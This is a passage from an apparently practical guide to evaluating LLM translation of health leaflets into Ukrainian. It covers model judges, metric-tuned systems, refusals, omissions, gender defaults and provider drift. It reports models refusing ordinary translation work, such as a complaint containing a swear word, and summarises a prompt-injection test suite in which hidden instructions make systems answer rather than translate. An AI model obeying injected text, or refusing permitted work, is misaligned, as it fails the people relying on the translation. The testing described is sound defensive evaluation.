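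The wording of the prompt strongly affected the scores. With GPT-5.2 and no worked examples, F1 was 31.2% with detailed definitions of each error type, 34.2% with a brief description, and 39.3% with the detailed definitions plus short illustrations of each type. Complete worked examples helped only if they were good. Those that several linguists had agreed on improved the results, while those from WMT's own annotations lowered F1 to 37.0%. Adding more examples mainly made the results more stable.

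Popov and colleagues chose their design in stages using the same 600 translations, which may have inflated the final figures, though they also checked one version on five other language directions. The study is encouraging for the office because Russian is close to Ukrainian. But the judge missed 18% of severe errors, and about three in ten of the errors it called severe were not severe by the experts' standard.

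### The case of Shy-hunyuan-MT

Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic score in all but one language pair at WMT 2025, but its results with human judges were disappointing. The organisers had published the automatic ranking as provisional and warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output.

A developer can tune a system to a metric in several ways. The system can write 50 versions of each sentence and keep the one with the highest score, or the one most similar to the other 49, as measured by the metric. The developer can also use the metric's score as a reward in training. Each method improves translations as long as the metric is right. But the metric overrates some bad translations, and a system that searches for high scores will find them. If COMET tends not to penalize a missing "no more than", the chosen version is more likely to lack it.

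Lavie and colleagues tested for this effect by removing the systems that might have been tuned to metrics, which left mainly general-purpose models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with the human ranking rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and MetricX-25's rose from 0.711 to 0.756. Agreement hardly changed for chrF and GPT-4.1, which developers seldom use as training targets. Trained metrics therefore look worse at WMT partly because competitors have tuned systems to them. The rankings are what one would expect if tuning had caused all of Shy-hunyuan-MT's drop, but they alone do not prove that it did.

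The office cannot know whether a provider trained its model against COMET or against a particular judge, so it should use at least two scoring methods that work differently. If it uses Gemini to pick the best of several versions, as the Amsterdam team did at WMT 2026, it should not also use Gemini to grade that version, because this would create the same problem.

### Missing text, invented text and useless text

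A translated paragraph that omits one warning can still read well, and every other sentence in it may be correct. BLEU and chrF lower the score slightly for the missing words, about as much as for a harmless paraphrase. A model judge has to detect that the warning is missing, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same problem in judges that check clinical notes written by AI. Those notes are not translations, but they are similar enough to health leaflets to worry the office.

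Omissions are also common. TransRubric reports that, in a sample of 5,000 texts from real use, 21.2% of the outputs from Tencent's previous model omitted or added something. SEGALE-QE, an entry at WMT 2025, split the source and translation into sentences, matched them up, and gave any unmatched sentence the worst possible score. This catches a missing sentence but can overlook a missing phrase, such as "no more than".

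WMT also asks researchers to find weaknesses in the metrics. In 2026, participants called Breakers wrote examples meant to produce wrong scores, every competing metric scored them, and the Breakers analysed the results. Similar tests in 2025 showed that metrics could give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source.

Some metrics miss unusable translations. Several systems at WMT 2025 wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second annotator reached an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, MetricX-25 49% and chrF 17%, even though the researchers had chosen each metric's cut-off to fit the same data.

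### Other languages and longer texts

Translations into German and Ukrainian can both score 85 and still differ in quality. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality in different languages and found that the metrics gave some languages higher scores for the same quality. As a result, average scores across languages disagreed with human judgement. Lavie and colleagues add that trained metrics tend to give translations into languages with little training text scores that are too low. The office can still compare three models on the same Ukrainian leaflets, because a uniform bias affects all three, but it cannot use the scores to decide whether its Polish leaflets are better than its Ukrainian ones.

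Model judges can also miss inconsistencies in long texts. Of FACET's three requests, only the consistency check covers a whole document. It changed about 10% of the scores but left the ranking of systems almost the same, and Kim and colleagues say the model had trouble keeping track of recurring terms over long texts. A judge that reads a 600-word leaflet all at once may therefore miss that a medicine's name changes halfway through. The office can request a separate check of each paragraph and include a list of the medicines and doses that must match throughout.

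### Judges that favour related models

A model judge may give higher scores to translations written by itself or a related model, perhaps because they resemble what it would have written. The scores in *Hy-MT3* are consistent with this bias but don't prove it. TransRubric, which averages the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, ranked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning first, at 94.1 out of 100. GEMBA, run with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, ranked it fourth. But Qwen3.8-Max with reasoning, a relative of the other TransRubric judge, ranked fifth under both methods. The methods also use different prompts, which could explain DeepSeek's higher rank under TransRubric.

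Model judges may also favour a style of translation. In both language pairs where FACET could compare human-corrected machine translations with human translations written from scratch, it ranked the corrected translations first and those written from scratch fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that the corrected translations may be more polished, or that the judge penalises the freedom a translator takes when starting from the source. Deciding between these explanations requires a human score. Until the office has one, it should not use a model judge to decide whether to keep its medical translator.

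### When the judge is also a hosted model

GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude are hosted models, so an office that uses one as a judge adds a second system it cannot inspect. Suppose the judge gives a translation model's leaflets an average score of 84 in December, and gives leaflets from the model that replaced it 87 in June. The new translations may be better, or the provider may have changed the judge. The office could rescore the December leaflets in June to find out, but only if the provider still offers the judge.

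The provider of Claude Sonnet 4 restricted access to the model during the research for *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of model judges that score school essays. The researchers kept the scores it had already given to one set of essays, but it never scored the second set. Kim and colleagues used a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 mini at temperature 0 and call FACET's judgements reproducible, but they can be reproduced only while OpenAI still serves that snapshot.

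An open-weight judge avoids most of these problems, because the office can keep it unchanged and rescore old translations with it. The loss in quality may be modest for ranking systems. At WMT 2025, the open-weight judges Command A and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.812 and 0.797 in ranking systems, against 0.833 for Claude 4. In the two language pairs without references, Qwen 2.5, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 0.696 against Claude's 0.729. The loss may be larger on single segments. In the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reprints, an entry built on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.510 on segments and 0.884 in ranking systems, against 0.736 and 0.924 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

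A fixed judge can still be consistently wrong. When Tencent ran TransRubric ten times on translations that its ten annotators had scored, the scores for a translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, about a fifth of that among the annotators. But TransRubric picked the better of two translations only 59.9% of the time, more often than the average annotator but less often than the best three annotators. Repeating the judgement reduces random variation but doesn't correct any mistake that all the runs share.

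The office therefore has to check its judge against people, and it already has most of what it needs:

1. It takes the 90 translations of its hard paragraphs (30 from each of three models) that the reader and the nurse have both checked.
2. It runs the judge on them without showing it the human marks, and asks for a list of errors as well as a score.
3. It counts how many of the major errors of meaning the judge found and how many of its alarms were false.
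4. It adds planted errors. Garland and Berger did this for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, by adding and removing words in 1,000 good segments and leaving another 1,000 alone. The office's reader can do it with more thought, for example by deleting a "not", doubling a dose or adding a sentence to 40 approved paragraphs, and mixing them with 40 untouched ones.
5. It saves the judge's parameters, prompt and results, and repeats the check if it changes any of them or adds a language.

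Suppose the reader and the nurse marked 20 major errors and the judge found 15 of them (again, illustrative figures). The judge's recall is 75%, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. The planted errors narrow that range, although real mistakes may be harder to spot than invented ones.

A judge with that record can still save the reader time. It can compare prompts on hundreds of ordinary paragraphs and flag which paragraphs of a new leaflet she should read first. WMT's 2026 task included a harder use, in which the judge's scores determine which segments are treated as error-free and can go out without a human check. Garland and Berger looked for a prompt for this use whose results would change little if the cut-off score shifted slightly. The office should not use any cut-off to skip human checking of doses, intervals and warnings, because a judge that misses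 a quarter of the major errors would let those errors reach parents.

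## Testing for failures that prompting introduces

An average score can be good even when a few translations are dangerous. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), four people rated machine translations of sentences about COVID-19 from 1 to 5. A 3 meant a crisis worker could just about use the translation, and a 1 meant it was incomprehensible or contained a critical error. Gemini's translations from Lingala, a Central African language, averaged 3.58, but 7.1% of them scored 1. An aid agency that looked only at the average would accept the system and miss these failures.

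At WMT, researchers use test suites to look for flaws "hidden in the average". A test suite is a set of source texts that focus on one kind of problem, together with a method of checking the translations. The organisers add these texts to the main test set and send them to the competing systems. Since 2026, each text can also have its own prompt, so a tester can study failures that depend on how the request is worded.

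When dedicated translation systems fail badly, they tend to repeat a word dozens of times or produce text unrelated to the source. A general-purpose model has learned to explain, apologise, decline requests and follow instructions, and it may do any of these instead of translating. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) described ChatGPT's worst outputs as mostly text in the wrong language, text that ran on beyond the source, and failed attempts to translate.

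### Refusals and blank answers

Models sometimes refuse to translate a text. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, a study from the translation company Language Weaver, Vasileva and Sim (2026) checked the lowest-scoring translations from WMT 2024 in three language pairs and found refusals because of vulgar language, threats or copyright. One model apologised and declined to translate a complaint about a computer file because the complaint contained a swear word. A model might also refuse to translate a health office's leaflet on overdoses or sexual health.

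Models also refuse when they barely know a language. Bansal and colleagues translated 2,100 pandemic-related sentences between English and each of 36 languages, many of them with little written text. Refusals and blank answers came almost entirely from three languages, two of which are in this table:

| Direction | Claude Haiku 4.5, refusals | GPT-4o, refusals or blanks | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, blanks |
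|---|---|---|---|
| English into Dinka | 45% | 24% | 55% |
| English into Kanuri | 37% | 9% | 79% |
| Dinka into English | 62% | 15% | None reported |
| Kanuri into English | 35% | 7% | None reported |

OpenAI's content filters blocked many translations into English, including 27% of GPT-5.4's translations from Lingala and 17% from Sorani Kurdish. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the filters had misfired or had caught mistranslations that were hateful. On translations from Luganda, GPT-5.4 scored 48.0 on chrF++ when blocked sentences were counted as blank and 56.8 when they were excluded. A tester should report both scores, because the first reflects what a user can expect from the service and the second measures only the translations that are delivered.

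A refusal can be better than a bad translation. It delays the office, but the office knows that it has no translation. When Claude declined to translate from Dinka, it often said that it lacked reliable knowledge of the language, and in one case it recommended an expert. Gemini translated the Dinka sentences anyway, and turned one about antiseptic soap into an instruction to kill people. The four raters gave the lowest score to between 38% and 60% of a sample of its translations.

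A program can catch most refusals by flagging empty answers, any stop reason other than a normal ending, translations much shorter than the source, and apologies in either language, since a refusal in fluent Ukrainian would pass a language check. Settings can also cause empty answers. GPT-5.4-mini returned them for low-resource languages when reasoning was switched on, apparently after using up its tokens. Machine Translate's programme for WMT 2026 lists a new test suite by Vasileva that covers refusals as well as added and invented text.

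### Comments around the translation

Researchers use the term "overgeneration" for text in the output that has no basis in the source. The most harmless kind surrounds the translation, such as an opening "Sure! Here is the translation:" or a note about the choice of words. In *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) measured how common this is by running 12 open-weight models on 66,000 sentences in 22 language pairs. They compared a prompt that only labelled the two languages, one that asked for a translation, and one that asked the model to output only the translation. For five of the models, the table gives the share of outputs that contained an explanation or text in the wrong language.

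| Model | Language labels only | "Translate" | "Translate" and output nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 97.3% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | Not tested | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 40.6% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| Tower-Plus, tuned for translation | 5.2% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Adding one clause to the prompt solved most of the problem. The remaining 3% may include false alarms, because the detector searched for English words such as "explanation" and very different models had nearly the same rate.

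Removing a comment is harder than noticing it. Qian and Scherrer built a benchmark of 9,900 outputs, each paired with the clean translation that a program should recover from it. Their first method splits an output at its line breaks, scores each line against the source with the metric COMETKiwi and keeps the best one. It recovered 51% of the translations from artificial examples but only 16% from real ones. Because it keeps only one line, it would discard 19 paragraphs of a 20-paragraph leaflet. The second method asks a language model to copy out the translation. The better of the two models tested, from the Qwen family, copied it exactly in 52% of real cases. The other, Aya Expanse, reworded about 40% of the translations that were already clean.

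Exact matching is strict, and some of the rewordings were harmless. But the office doesn't want a second model to change a sentence about doses that the first translated correctly. It is safer to reject any output that contains a comment, send the request again and log the first attempt as a failure.

### Additions and inventions inside the translation

Extra content is more dangerous when it reads like part of the text. In one of Vasileva and Sim's examples, the English source mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation attributes the programme to North Korea. They call such small, plausible additions "minimally detached". At the other extreme, the whole output may be unrelated to the source. Researchers usually call invented content a "hallucination", although Vasileva and Sim prefer "confabulation".

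They tried two ways of finding additions. The first was a quality estimation model that they trained further on translations with artificial additions. The second, CheckAlign, works as follows:

1. A program links each word of the translation to the source words it translates.
2. It goes through the translation and marks every word without a link.
3. If two or more such words stand next to each other, it reports an addition.

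In 197 segments translated from English into Italian, 22 of which contained a small addition, CheckAlign found 17 of the additions but also raised 59 false alarms. The trained model raised no false alarms but found only four additions. The five that CheckAlign missed were all single words, such as "breathtaking" added to describe a view of the sea. In a medicine leaflet, a single added word such as "only" could change the advice on who should take the medicine.

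Some additions help the reader. One model translated "A&E", the British abbreviation for a hospital's emergency department, with the ordinary Italian term for an emergency room. Another translation turned "Al's was around the corner" into "Al's shop was around the corner". Good human translators also do this, which is called explicitation. Vasileva and Sim argue that a detector should leave such additions alone, but they have no reliable way to tell helpful additions from invented ones. Only three of CheckAlign's 59 false alarms were clearly explicitation, and many of the others arose because one language needs more words than the other.

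The office can therefore let its reader decide, using the rule that an addition is acceptable if English readers would already understand it from the source and it changes no instruction. Translating "GP" as *сімейний лікар* ("family doctor") is acceptable under this rule, but adding "(paracetamol)" after "fever medicine" is not, because a parent may have a different medicine with different doses.

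How often a model invents things depends on the test texts and even more on the source language. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) introduced a benchmark called HalloMTBench because leading models had a hallucination rate of 0% on older test sets, and it reports significant rates for the same kind of model on the new one. In the crisis study, raters gave the lowest score to at most 2.4% of translations from Hindi, far below the share for Dinka. Gemini translated a Nigerian Fulfulde sentence about measures for quantifying mortality as "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll," which an aid worker who could not read Fulfulde would have no reason to doubt.

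Bansal and colleagues called a system usable if it reached 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++. By that standard, no system was usable for translating from English into the languages that aid organisations had prioritised, except Khmer and Lingala. The thresholds are rough, and they did not test Ukrainian.

### Missing text

An omission is content in the source that the translation leaves out, such as the exception "unless the child is under three months" after advice to wait a day before calling a doctor. Good figures on current models' omission rates are scarce, since the counts of PaLM's omissions date from 2022 and Tencent's rate combines omissions with additions. The office has to measure its own rate, and it can't rely on automatic metrics to do this because many of them miss omissions.

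An alignment check in the other direction, from the source to the translation, would mark English words that have no Ukrainian counterpart. It would probably raise many false alarms, as CheckAlign did. A simpler program can compare the number of paragraphs, the telephone numbers, the units and the names of medicines. It also has to recognise every Ukrainian form of numbers written as words, since "four" can appear as *чотири*, *чотирьох* or *чотирма*. For the riskiest paragraphs, the reader should list every dose, limit, exception and warning in the English text before she sees a translation, then tick off each one she finds in it.

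### The wrong language

Sometimes a model translates into the wrong language or doesn't translate at all. In Qian and Scherrer's experiment, eight of the 12 models did this in fewer than 1% of outputs when the prompt asked for only the translation, while the worst model did it in 14%. The overall rate can hide a complete failure in one language. When Bansal and colleagues requested Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini always wrote Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script. The cheaper GPT-5.4-mini wrote Kurmanji.

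Programs that identify languages work well on long texts but can confuse related languages in short ones. For the office, the obvious risk is a Russian sentence or phrase in a Ukrainian leaflet. The letters *ы*, *э*, *ё* and *ъ* exist in Russian but not in Ukrainian, so a program can search each paragraph for them. This catches most Russian sentences but misses Russian words spelled only with letters that both languages share, so the reader has to find those.

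### Instructions inside the source text

The source text can contain instructions of its own. A vaccination leaflet might say, "Answer these questions before your appointment." The model should translate that sentence and the questions after it, but it might answer the questions instead. Someone can also exploit this weakness by hiding an instruction in a text, which is known as prompt injection.

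In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested the systems at WMT 2024 with general-knowledge questions. Some versions of the questions included an added instruction to answer them instead of translating them. A language model judged what each system had done. The table compares results for the plain questions with results for questions that had the simplest kind of added instruction.

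| Type of system | Plain questions, translated | With an instruction, translated | With an instruction, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 92% | 48% | 46% |
| Language models tuned for translation | 93% | 65% | 26% |
| Commercial online translators | 91% | 76% | 14% |

The three types performed almost equally on plain questions, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. Across individual systems, translation quality explained only about 14% of the variation in how often an added instruction succeeded. The judging model also made mistakes, classifying about 6% of responses to plain questions as answers. GPT-4, Claude 3 and the other general-purpose models in this test now have successors, so the percentages are no guide to how current models behave.

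The office can run a similar test with harmless material, using leaflets that contain questionnaires, forms and commands such as "List your child's allergies", and check that the questions and commands are still questions and commands in Ukrainian. It can also check that each translated question ends in a question mark, a simple test that Miceli-Barone and Sun used. The office writes its own leaflets, so the risk of a deliberate attack is low. The risk would rise if the office began to translate emails from the public, so it should test again before doing that.

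### Defaulting to one gender

English often leaves a person's gender open where Ukrainian has to specify it. "The doctor who examined your child" becomes *лікар, який оглянув вашу дитину* for a man and *лікарка, яка оглянула вашу дитину* for a woman. Either translation can be right, so a gender default shows up only as a pattern across many such sentences, for instance when nearly every doctor is translated as a man and nearly every nurse as a woman. *Assumed Identities*, by Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, therefore measures it from a model's combined answers.

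Dedicated translation systems and instruction-following models both have gender defaults. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that the open-weight models Llama 2 and TowerBase used masculine forms about 85% of the time when the sentence gave no clue to gender. TowerInstruct, which was trained to follow instructions, used feminine forms about 25% of the time. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports that every system tested preferred masculine forms when translating occupations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. The translations partly reflected real gender differences between occupations but exaggerated the masculine default.

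Machine Translate also lists a WMT 2026 test suite by Öztop on occupations and masculine defaults in Turkish-to-English translation. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so the English translation often has to add a gender.

To test for a default gender, the office can write 100 short sentences about doctors, nurses, pharmacists and parents, and count the masculine and feminine forms used for each in the translations. Using the masculine form for a doctor is unlikely to change how a parent treats a fever, so the office may class this as a minor fault. It can also state its preferred forms in the prompt. The fault is more serious if the English text identifies a woman and the Ukrainian text refers to her as a man, because the translation is then wrong.

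### What 300 clean leaflets can rule out

Suppose a model translates 300 leaflets without a single refusal. If it refuses a share p of all leaflets, the chance of 300 leaflets without a refusal is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the office sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A true failure rate of about 1% is therefore still possible at 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, all 300 leaflets would be clean less than one time in 20. For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of leaflets gives nearly the same upper limit. The last column below shows what the highest plausible rate would mean for the office's next 40 leaflets.

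| Leaflets tested, no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in the next 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | Over 99% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 33% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4% |

The calculation assumes that the leaflets resemble the ones the office will translate later and that failures are independent. Translating the same 12 leaflets 25 times each produces 300 outputs but doesn't show how well the model would translate other leaflets. The calculation also assumes that the checker finds every failure. If a judge catches only 75% of them, finding no failures in 300 leaflets is consistent with a true failure rate of about 1.3%.

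Large tests are practical for failures that a program can detect. The office could have the model translate 300 old leaflets from other health agencies and automatically check the output for refusals, comments, Russian letters and missing telephone numbers. Models may have seen some of these leaflets in training, but that matters less here than when measuring quality. Finding errors of meaning requires a human reader, who would need about 130 hours to check 300 leaflets of 20 paragraphs each at the speed of WMT's Japanese annotators. For those errors, the 30 hard paragraphs are a better use of her time.

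### A pass rule that depends on severity

Suppose two models reach the final round, and the reader scores both on the 240 ordinary and 30 hard paragraphs. Model A averages 91 out of 100 and model B averages 88. The table lists their failures, with the usual MQM penalties and the penalties the office has chosen for its leaflets. All figures are illustrative.

| Failure | Model A | Model B | Usual points each | Office's points each |
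|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing dose, time limit or warning | 3 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Other major error of meaning | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Refusal, or a whole paragraph in the wrong language | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Minor error or added comment | 20 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total with the usual points** | **55** | **100** | | |
| **Total with the office's points** | **340** | **85** | | |

Model A has the better average and the lower penalty under the usual scheme, but B has a clearly lower penalty under the office's scheme. The office gives a refusal only 2 points because its program will detect it and an employee can send the paragraph to a human translator. A wrong dose gets 100 because a parent couldn't detect it. B has the lower penalty whenever a dangerous error gets more than 15 points, so the exact figure matters little here.

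The office should choose the points before it sees any results, or it could adjust them to suit a model it already prefers. It can also add a rule that applies regardless of points. In this case, a model fails if it makes any error of the first type or if its total exceeds 100. Without the first condition, a model that got one dose wrong could still pass if it made no other errors.

Three dangerous errors by A and none by B is not strong evidence that B is safer. If both models were equally likely to make such errors, A would make all three by chance one time in eight. The office could write another 30 hard paragraphs and run both models on them before it signs a contract. If it tries to fix A by naming the three dangers in the prompt, it should test that prompt on the new paragraphs too.

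## Measuring run-to-run variation and changes over time

The office compared models A and B on one translation of each leaflet. If it sends the same leaflets again, some of the wording will differ, and model A may make one dangerous error or five instead of three. Until the office knows how much its results vary when nothing has changed, it can't tell whether one model is better than another or whether a model has become worse since last month.

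### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperatures above zero, translations vary between runs by design. Hosted models often vary at temperature zero too, although the same prompt should then always give the same translation.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can affect its result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. A language model does a vast number of additions for every token, and the rounding slightly alters the probabilities. This makes no difference when one token is much more probable than the others. But if *мийте* and *помийте* are almost tied as translations of "wash", rounding can determine which one appears in the translation, and the text after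 the verb may then differ too.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) explains what changes the order in which numbers are added. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and batches are larger at busy times. The software splits up its sums in whatever way is fastest for the batch size. A leaflet's translation can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

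Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, and the most common version appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. With that software, a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26.

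Hardware and routing add further variation, because a provider may send successive requests to different machines. In August 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recorded the log-probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Over two weeks, the values fluctuated around steady averages.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, measured how common such variation is. The team sent very short prompts to 131 inexpensive endpoints at temperature 0, three times each. On 78% of the endpoints, at least one prompt produced different first words, though most prompts did not. On nine small open-weight models the team ran itself, between 0.5% and 6% of 20,000 prompts produced more than one first token. A Ukrainian leaflet of about 2,000 tokens has many more places where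 two words can be almost equally likely, so five runs will probably give five slightly different texts.

Different wording is often equally good, as with Queens and New York City, but an error can also appear in some runs and not others. If a model gets a dosing interval wrong in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the error, and five runs reduce that chance to 33%. The office should run its hard paragraphs several times and count any error that appears in at least one run.

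### How many leaflets and how many runs

Suppose the office translates n leaflets r times with each of two models. For each leaflet, it subtracts one model's average score from the other's, then averages these differences over the leaflets. Both models translate the same leaflets, so a difficult leaflet lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

Two kinds of variation remain. The first model may be better on some leaflets and worse on others, and s_doc is the standard deviation of these true differences. Repeated runs of the same leaflet also give different results, and s_run is the standard deviation of the difference from one run to the next. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average difference and the true one, is:

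SE = √( s_doc²/n + s_run²/(n × r) )

The number of runs appears only in the second term, because translating a leaflet again gives no information about other leaflets. The table shows the standard error for s_doc = 6 and s_run = 5 (illustrative figures, in points out of 100).

| Leaflets | One run | Five runs | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.25 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
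| 500 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Translating the same 100 leaflets five times takes as many translations as translating 500 leaflets once, but gives a standard error almost twice as large. With 100 leaflets, no number of runs can bring the standard error below 0.60. An office that can afford more translations should usually translate more leaflets rather than repeat the same ones.

With 12 leaflets and one run, a difference of up to about 5 points could be due to chance, so model A's average of 91 against model B's 88 is weak evidence that A is better. The office can't solve this by counting its 240 paragraphs as 240 separate texts. Paragraphs from the same leaflet share a subject and vocabulary, and the model translates them together, so their translations tend to be similar in quality.

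To estimate s_run, the office can translate each of the 12 leaflets five times with each model and measure how much the scores for the same leaflet vary. If a person or a model judge scores every run afresh, the estimate also includes the scorer's inconsistency, as it should, because that inconsistency will affect later tests too.

### Versions, retirements and silent updates

In 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changes in hosted models. They tested two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released a few months apart, and found that the newer versions did better on some tasks and worse on others. The versions were openly different, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, so the study did not show that a fixed version had changed, although many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating.

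Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that part of the measured decline was a change of format. The newer GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code. The test tried to run the whole answer as a program, so it counted even working code as a failure. Similarly, if an updated model starts writing "Here is the translation" above each leaflet, its BLEU score falls even though the Ukrainian is as good as before.

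A retirement is the easiest change to prepare for, since the provider normally announces a date after which requests to the old model fail. Sometimes, though, the provider redirects those requests to a different model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company published this in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have kept using the old name and received the new model's answers. The same thing happens when a provider moves a general model name to a newer version.

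Silent updates, in which a provider changes the model or its settings without announcing it, are harder to establish. In *Log Probability Tracking*, Chauvin and colleagues looked for them on 189 endpoints from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the prompt "x", requested one token, and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. They averaged these over 24 requests and compared the result with the previous 24. They counted a change only if the average log-probability moved by more than 1.0 (a factor of about 2.7 in probability) and the movement was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They needed such strict limits because, over roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, a 5% significance threshold would have raised thousands of false alarms.

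They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, while the 14 at Fireworks, another hosting company, had nine. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, so publishing a model's parameters does not guarantee that a hosting company's version will stay the same. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

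Without the providers' confirmation, nobody knows how many of these changes mattered. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a small correction to the tokenizer. Comparing neighbouring days could also miss a gradual change. And the method needs log-probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them on request.

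A product built on a model can change while the model stays fixed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes the company made to its programming tool and related products in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests found no harm from the new instruction, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The changes did not affect the API. If the office had been translating 600-word leaflets through such a product, it might have received shortened translations without changing anything itself.

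### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Faults in the machines and software that run a model can also reduce the quality of its output while the model and its name stay the same. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic found three separate faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises.

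The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It began on 5 August and grew worse from 29 August, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to that model. An unofficial summary of the company's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, adds that the routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to a wrong server would probably be sent there again. The share of affected requests also depended on where customers bought access, and it never exceeded 0.18% through Amazon's cloud service.

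The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third fault was an error in the software that picks the most likely next tokens, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

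Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each fault produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted it took too long to notice the faults. Anthropic also said it never lowers quality because of demand.

An outside check would have easily caught some of these errors, since a program that searches Ukrainian leaflets for Thai and Chinese characters takes only a few minutes to write. The misrouting would have been much harder to find. If 16% of requests go wrong independently, the chance that at least one of 12 leaflets is affected is 88%, but at a rate of 1% it falls to 11%. Sticky routing makes detection even less likely, because all 12 leaflets might go to a healthy server. Sending several small batches at different times over new connections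 therefore gives a better chance of detection than sending one large batch.

### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection* uses run-to-run variation to find changes. Its method relies on border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the answer. If g is the gap between the model's raw scores for two leading tokens, and T is the temperature, the probability of the first of them is:

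p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, so that g = 0 and each appears half the time. A small update then raises g to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50% to 51.2%, a change that would take thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, p jumps to 99.3%. If one token had already led by 2 points, it would have appeared almost every time at this lower temperature, both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, nearly any small change to the parameters becomes easy to detect on a tied prompt and impossible to detect on any other.

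The method works as follows:

1. A program sends many very short prompts at temperature 0, three times each.
2. It keeps five prompts that produced more than one first token.
3. It sends each of these 50 times and records how often each token appears.
4. At every later check, it sends each prompt three times and compares the new shares with the recorded ones.

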